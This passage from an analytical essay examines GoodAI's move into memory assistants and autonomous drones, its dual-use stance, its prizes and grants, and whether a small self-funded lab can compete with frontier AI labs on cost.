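All of these models are now old, and the large companies have since built memory into their own assistants. GoodAI called Charlie the first personal assistant with long-term memory, but OpenAI had begun testing a memory feature in ChatGPT about two weeks earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and Google and Anthropic have added memory to Gemini and Claude. GoodAI had written that Charlie's future depended on its becoming profitable. It posted a major update to Charlie later in 2024 and improved the memory in AI People that December, but its last post on memory is from March 2025, a month before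 AI People closed.

### From ground control to Prometheus

In the November 2022 interview, Rosa said that GoodAI was looking into groups of drones that would carry different sensors and complement one another, and that some of his staff were simply passionate about drones. From February 2023 the company ran a pilot project with Community Crime Prevention, a non-profit organisation in Hout Bay, South Africa. Rosa (2023) argued in *Collective intelligence in practice* that drones could do much more for public safety if they were cheaper and if people without special training could fly them. A swarm of small, disposable drones might then replace a few expensive ones. GoodAI's control software, Groundstation, was meant to let an operator set high-level goals while the drones flew themselves.

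That summer GoodAI combined its language-model and drone work. *LLM Agent taught to control drones* (Rosa, 2023) describes an agent that began with no knowledge of the drone's control interface. Its teachers first dictated exact commands. The agent saved working code as reusable functions, corrected its own errors, and moved on to harder flights such as a circle with a 50-metre radius. It also learned to search the area between four points in strips 10 metres wide.

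According to GoodAI, the South African Civil Aviation Authority approved Groundstation for remote drone operations in December 2024. The approval is probably the strongest outside endorsement of any GoodAI product. A prototype charging dock followed in June 2025.

Prometheus, announced that November, was more ambitious. In four months, four engineers built two drones and a separate self-charging dock. The drones took off, landed and recharged on their own. They could fly indoors by mapping their surroundings while tracking their position on the map.

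When a reader asked how a text-based language model could fly a drone, Rosa explained that the drone sends the model its goal and a text description of what its camera sees. The model returns a command such as "move to this position" or "rotate 90 degrees", and separate software on the drone carries it out, so the model doesn't control the motors. The jealous wife character runs on almost the same loop.

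One person can now reproduce the language-model part of Prometheus, though its mapping, collision avoidance and docking are harder to copy. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) had Anthropic's model fly a toy drone by sending it short text commands. But his drone had no obstacle sensing, and he pointed out that a fast-moving drone can't wait seconds for a model to respond.

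Another reader pointed out that the language model ran in the cloud, although Rosa had advertised drones that needed no signal. He replied that his team was working on a smaller model that would run on the drone. He had also listed short flight times, glass and very narrow corridors among the problems still to solve.

In April 2026 a drone flew into a building through a window, through smoke and narrow corridors, and back out without GPS or a pilot. Rosa reported that the team guided it with "a few clicks of a mouse", so the flight tested navigation more than an AI's ability to work out a mission from a spoken request. The second prototype followed in June, and GoodAI again said that it needed no signal.

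The product page in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that. Near the top, Rosa wrote that each drone runs its own model on board. Further down, he wrote that a cloud model currently controlled one real drone, and several drones only in simulation. Onboard models were left to the third and last phase of the roadmap. Perhaps the second prototype can navigate without a connection but still needs one for the language model. Either way, GoodAI hadn't yet shown a real swarm like the one in the project's slogan. The page illustrates its story of a swarm helping firefighters with an AI-generated concept video.

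### Looking for customers and a chief executive

When Rosa announced the spin-out, he said the bottleneck was now turning the technology into a reliable business rather than making it work. He wanted a founding chief executive to run trials with customers and raise a first round of investment. By July 2026 the product page no longer listed that job, so he may have filled it or given up on it. By August GoodAI had not announced an appointment, any funding or a named trial customer, and it was still asking fire brigades and industrial firms to test the drones.

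GoodAI isn't the only group in Prague working in this field. The Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU, 2026) reported that its robotics researchers gave flight demonstrations in April as part of a project on agile drone swarms that work without GPS or remote human control.

Rosa gives sensible reasons for building drones. A drone in a collapsed building or a tunnel may have no radio link to its operator, so he thinks full autonomy is the only solution. He also wants Europe to have its own technology of this kind. But in 2023 he argued for games because unreliable agents do little harm there, and that argument counts against drones. A drone that gets lost in a burning building is much closer to the self-driving car he was glad to avoid. Testing dangerous cases in the simulator first helps, but customers will judge how the real drones perform.

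### Defence uses

In 2017 Rosa warned about armed drones. GoodAI now calls Prometheus "dual-use by design" on its product page, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and invites investment from defence funds. Rosa calls this stance pragmatic. He writes that GoodAI will start with rescue and industrial work but is open to defence applications "that align with European security and democratic values". He also argues that somebody will build such drones anyway, so what matters is who builds them and where.

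The military use Rosa names is logistics in places where an enemy is jamming signals, which is very different from using the drones as weapons. However, he doesn't rule out armed versions, and he plans to license the software to other drone makers, who might arm theirs. He also doesn't mention his earlier warning, so it is unclear whether he still opposes arming drones.

The danger has since become less hypothetical. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, relayed a New York Times report that an AI-guided drone had killed three people in Zaporizhzhia that July. It was apparently heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. These may be the first reported civilian deaths of the war from a fully AI-guided system. Someone who believes Europe needs such technology for its defence could see the attack as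 a reason to build it. But the attack also shows how a navigation error can kill bystanders when a drone carries explosives, and GoodAI is still trying to make indoor navigation reliable.

### The ten-year target

In 2015, Rosa gave ten years as the low end of his estimate for achieving general AI. In 2023, though, his Forbes interviewer called ten years the deadline he had set himself, and Rosa didn't object. He said the plan could still succeed, and that if it did, it would be "thanks to GPT systems that we didn't invent". In that case, GoodAI would have built general AI on top of those systems.

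In January 2024, ten years after the project started inside Keen, GoodAI had an unreleased game, a memory system it was about to publish, and the trial in Hout Bay. By July 2025, ten years after the public announcement, it had released and then closed AI People, published Charlie Mnemonic and the benchmark, and won South African approval for Groundstation. None of these was general AI. The agent that learned to fly a drone in 2023 perhaps came closest in spirit, because it learned a new skill from instruction and retained it. But people had to guide it through the first steps, and most of its general knowledge came from a language model that GoodAI hadn't trained.

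## Whether a small lab can compete with frontier labs

People outside GoodAI have written very little about it as a competitor, and much of that is by writers with some tie to the company. Nobody seems to have published an independent test comparing its architectures with a frontier lab's.

The most systematic source is the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, in which Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every active AGI project and counted 72, run from 37 countries. They classed GoodAI as medium-sized, meaning roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest projects, and the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. They recorded GoodAI's aims as humanitarian and intellectual, and counted it as active on safety partly because it reported having a dedicated safety team. But they took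 the aims from the projects' own statements and didn't rate any project's chances of success, and Rosa commented on a draft of the survey.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *You Wot?* mocked the launch in 2015, asking whether it was a late April Fool's joke and suggesting that the AI might manage to finish one of Keen's own games. It also fairly pointed out that far bigger companies and universities were working on the same thing. By about mid-2021, VentureBeat was treating the company with respect, though much of its article quotes GoodAI's PR manager. The article's only objection came from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who argued that general intelligence doesn't exist because even human intelligence is specialised. That objection applies equally to large labs such as DeepMind, so it has no bearing on whether a small lab can keep up with them.

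Researchers have commented just as little. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubted in 2015 that Brain Simulator could lead to general AI, later joined the advisory board of GoodAI's prize contest, according to Danaylov's (2018) *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*. Tomáš Mikolov, a well-known language-model researcher, found it "amazing that Marek takes AI research so seriously", but he is quoted in CIIRC's *GoodAI grant for Tomáš Mikolov*, when he received Rosa's money. The most useful criticism, which Rosa himself relayed, is that GoodAI hadn't shown Badger to be better than the alternatives.

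### Problems that others neglect

Because a small lab can't outspend DeepMind, the case for one depends on working where money doesn't yet decide the outcome. Rosa said in the *Marek Rosa* interview that researchers should choose projects "because other people are not doing it". He had been prepared for GoodAI to be "completely stuck for the first five years", which few investors would accept. In a 2017 essay on Danaylov's blog, Rosa wrote that three groups at GoodAI were working on different architectures and that everyone could choose what to work on.

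Working on neglected problems is a reasonable strategy, but a problem can be neglected because it is too hard, or because nobody can tell when they have solved it. Rosa also wanted help from people he couldn't hire, and GoodAI tried to reach them with prizes, grants and a conference.

### What the prizes and grants achieved

In February 2017 Rosa pledged $5 million for the General AI Challenge, a series of contests planned to run over several years. In the first, entrants had to build an agent that uses old skills to learn new ones faster, which was the central problem of GoodAI's own framework. The agents exchanged bytes with CommAI-env, the language-centred rival to GoodAI's School for AI, and received feedback on their behaviour.

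Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that over 500 people registered but only 13 entries arrived. GoodAI tested eight agents on a secret set of tasks, and the best completed nearly 25 percent of them, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. The main prize required completing all of them. The jury named no winner and divided $7,000 among four finalists. One was a Microsoft engineer who had worked more than 150 hours in his evenings and weekends. GoodAI's full-time researchers had already spent three years on general AI, so a month's worth of spare-time work was unlikely to solve the problem.

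Entrants in the second round, in 2018, proposed ways to prevent a race in which AI developers neglect safety. The 59 entries included a classification of global solutions to AI safety and a proposal for an AI engineers' guild. In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) announced $15,000 for the best six. These were policy proposals, so they couldn't have brought GoodAI closer to a working system.

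Rosa had planned to continue the first round in 2018, but GoodAI's *Round results* lists only these two rounds. Together they paid out $22,000, or 0.44 percent of the $5 million. Some of the shortfall is fair, since a sponsor doesn't owe a prize that nobody has won, but the second round offered only $15,000.

GoodAI's next contest was the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, which tested AI agents on tasks from animal intelligence research. Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organised it, with GoodAI as a partner. GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics, training environment released!* (2019) credits Amazon's cloud business and other sponsors with tripling the prize pool to $30,000. Even if GoodAI had paid for the whole original pool, its prizes across the three contests would total about $32,000.

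This contest produced the most useful result of the three. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, reported that 60 teams had trained agents for four months without seeing the test tasks. The best score was 88 percent on simple Y-shaped mazes, but 26 percent on tasks that required remembering an object after it went out of sight, and under 10 percent on tasks that required using objects as tools. The overall winner used a standard learning algorithm and designed its training arenas by hand. The contest gave researchers a reusable set of 900 tests that exposed a weakness in the agents of the time, but it didn't produce a new architecture.

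GoodAI launched a $300,000 grant fund in August 2020 and says it has now awarded $900,000 in grants, about 40 times what the first two contests paid. That total equals five or six months of the company's spending at its 2023 rate. By the time of VentureBeat's article, nine projects had received over $650,000, an average of at least $72,000 each. That is a useful sum for a university group, and the grants let GoodAI reach people at MIT and Carnegie Mellon who wouldn't have moved to Prague.

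GoodAI lists eight papers that came out of the grants. One of them, *Noether Networks* (2021), describes a method that learns which quantities stay constant in a scene, as energy does in physics, and uses them to make better predictions. The work is respectable, but its acknowledgements name the National Science Foundation, the US Air Force and Navy research offices, Honda and Google as well as GoodAI, so it is hard to say how much of it would have happened without Rosa. Applicants had to propose something that would advance Badger. GoodAI's suggested questions included how to prove that an agent's learning happens in the inner loop, and how to prove that a learned policy hasn't overfitted to its training tasks. These were Badger's central unsolved problems, and GoodAI hasn't announced that a grantee solved them. The company no longer gives new grants.

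The Human-Level AI conference in August 2018 brought three existing conferences together in Prague. Its co-organiser Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, named speakers from DeepMind, Facebook and Uber in an interview with Velinger (2018), *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*. In a poll midway through the conference, more than 40 percent of respondents expected general AI within five to ten years. The Facebook speaker was Mikolov, who received the first GoodAI grant two years later, so the conference may have helped GoodAI make contacts, but it doesn't show that GoodAI could compete with labs like DeepMind.

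### The gap in money

GoodAI was spending about $2 million a year in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that year that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the final training run of GPT-4.5 had cost about $400 million. It also estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

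The cheapest well-known comparison is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 and paid for through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| What the money bought | Cost | Multiple of GoodAI's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final training | $5.6 million | 2.8 |
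| GPT-4, training | over $100 million | over 50 |
| GPT-4.5, final training run | about $400 million | 200 |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | about $5 billion | 2,500 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because GoodAI's $2 million also had to cover all its failed experiments, salaries and offices. The cost of a single successful run leaves out the work of finding out which run to do, which costs much more.

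For the same reason, the DeepSeek figure is less encouraging than it looks. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and trial runs. High-Flyer had also spent about a billion yuan (roughly $140 million), enough to fund GoodAI for 70 years, on a computing cluster with around 10,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek showed that an owner-funded lab outside the largest technology companies could come close to the frontier, but not that thirty people could do so on $2 million a year.

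Small labs also have trouble keeping any advantage they gain by adding to other companies' models, as GoodAI found with its memory system. Even if a small team is first with something useful, the next model may make it unnecessary within a few months.

### Can a better algorithm replace scale?

GoodAI's best argument against the need for scale was based on the human brain. Afanasjeva told Velinger that the brain runs on about as much power as a 30-watt light bulb and doesn't need millions of examples to learn something. So a far more efficient way of learning must exist, and finding it may depend more on a good idea than on a large budget.

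The brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but the method may still be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. In Badger's terms, Afanasjeva counted the computation needed for the inner loop but left out the outer loop, which GoodAI itself expected to need a great deal.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a better precedent for small labs. It came from Google, but its inventors trained the larger of their original models in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, an experiment GoodAI could have afforded.

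But once somebody publishes such an idea, the labs with the most compute benefit most from it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, and that growth in compute had contributed even more to progress. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grows with scale. A small lab might therefore invent a design as good as the transformer, test it at the only size it can afford, see a small improvement and drop it.

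John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, is a second test of the idea. It has no connection with Rosa's studio, but Carmack, like Rosa, is a game programmer who moved into general AI. He raised $20 million for the company in 2022, more than GoodAI had spent in eight years, and has avoided building on language models. In a talk in May 2025, he showed an agent learning to play a real Atari console with a camera and a robotic joystick. He also said that agents that learn a series of games lose their skill at the earlier ones, which he treated as an open problem.

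In April 2015, Rosa set a milestone of building an agent that learns many games without forgetting any of them. Ten years later, a better-funded small lab with a famous founder was still working on the same problem. I think this is some evidence that Rosa picked a real problem, and rather stronger evidence that being small and independent isn't enough to solve it.

A small lab could show that it can compete by publishing a method that learns new tasks without losing old ones and outperforms a transformer given the same compute. Others would then have to repeat the comparison with, say, 10 and 100 times as much compute and find that the advantage holds. GoodAI's Badger never reached the first comparison.

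### Can a lab advance AI on rented models?

In models, GoodAI has become a customer of the frontier labs and no longer competes with them, and Rosa himself would credit GPT systems if his plan succeeded. But an agent also needs memory, tools, and a way to notice and correct its mistakes, and a small team can work on all of these.

Doing so is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the slowest of those rates, GoodAI's memory experiments, which cost $7,200, would have cost $800 a year later. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Anyone with enough hardware can modify a model like that, whereas a lab that rents a closed model can only send it prompts and use whatever training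 options its owner sells.

Low prices help every small lab equally, though, and the large labs too, so they make the research possible without giving GoodAI an advantage. To gain one, GoodAI needs something that a new base model doesn't supply. Its drones may be a better bet than its memory system was, because a better language model won't by itself provide a charging dock or flight data from smoky corridors.

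This question is the easiest of the three to test. GoodAI could run its agents on each new generation of models and compare them with the same models using only their makers' tools. If its agents keep their advantage from one generation to the next, GoodAI has added something to the field. If the advantage shrinks each time, as the memory results suggest it would, GoodAI has been filling gaps that the large labs would soon have filled themselves.

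### Does an owner's money bring patience or drift?

Rosa's money did give GoodAI more time. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues judged 12 of them inactive, and GoodAI was among the 33 still active.

DeepSeek is the best example in favor of owner funding. Liang could buy chips before he had a product to justify them, and he kept the lab working on language models. But he also had far more money than Rosa, so it is hard to say how much his patience alone contributed.

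Carmack, by contrast, raised $20 million from investors for Keen Technologies. He said he could have provided the money himself, but that having other people's money at stake gives him "a greater sense of discipline and determination", according to 80 Level's *John Carmack's AGI Startup Keen Technologies Raises $20 Milllion*.

GoodAI's record partly supports him. An outside backer would probably have asked what became of the $5 million in prizes. In 2020 the company's website still described building general AI as "not about making money", which is hard to reconcile with Rosa's later account of his goals. In the 2017 essay he mentioned an office clock counting down to general AI, with 3,482 days left. The countdown would have ended around the start of September 2026, by which time GoodAI was looking for customers for its drones.

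Still, GoodAI's turn from Badger to language models wasn't necessarily drift. Language models were working and Badger wasn't, so an investor might well have demanded the same change sooner. OpenAI, which had outside money, made a similar change when it gave up robotics and game-playing agents to concentrate on language models. GoodAI's games and drones are harder to defend as steps towards general AI.

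GoodAI's history alone can't show how self-funding affected the lab, because there is no investor-funded GoodAI to compare it with. A fair comparison would take owner-funded and investor-funded labs of similar size, record what each promised and by when, and check whether their changes of plan followed from experimental results. The 72 projects in the 2020 survey would be a good starting point. The drone company may also provide a small test if outsiders invest in it and set conditions, since its record of keeping to plans could then be compared with GoodAI's.
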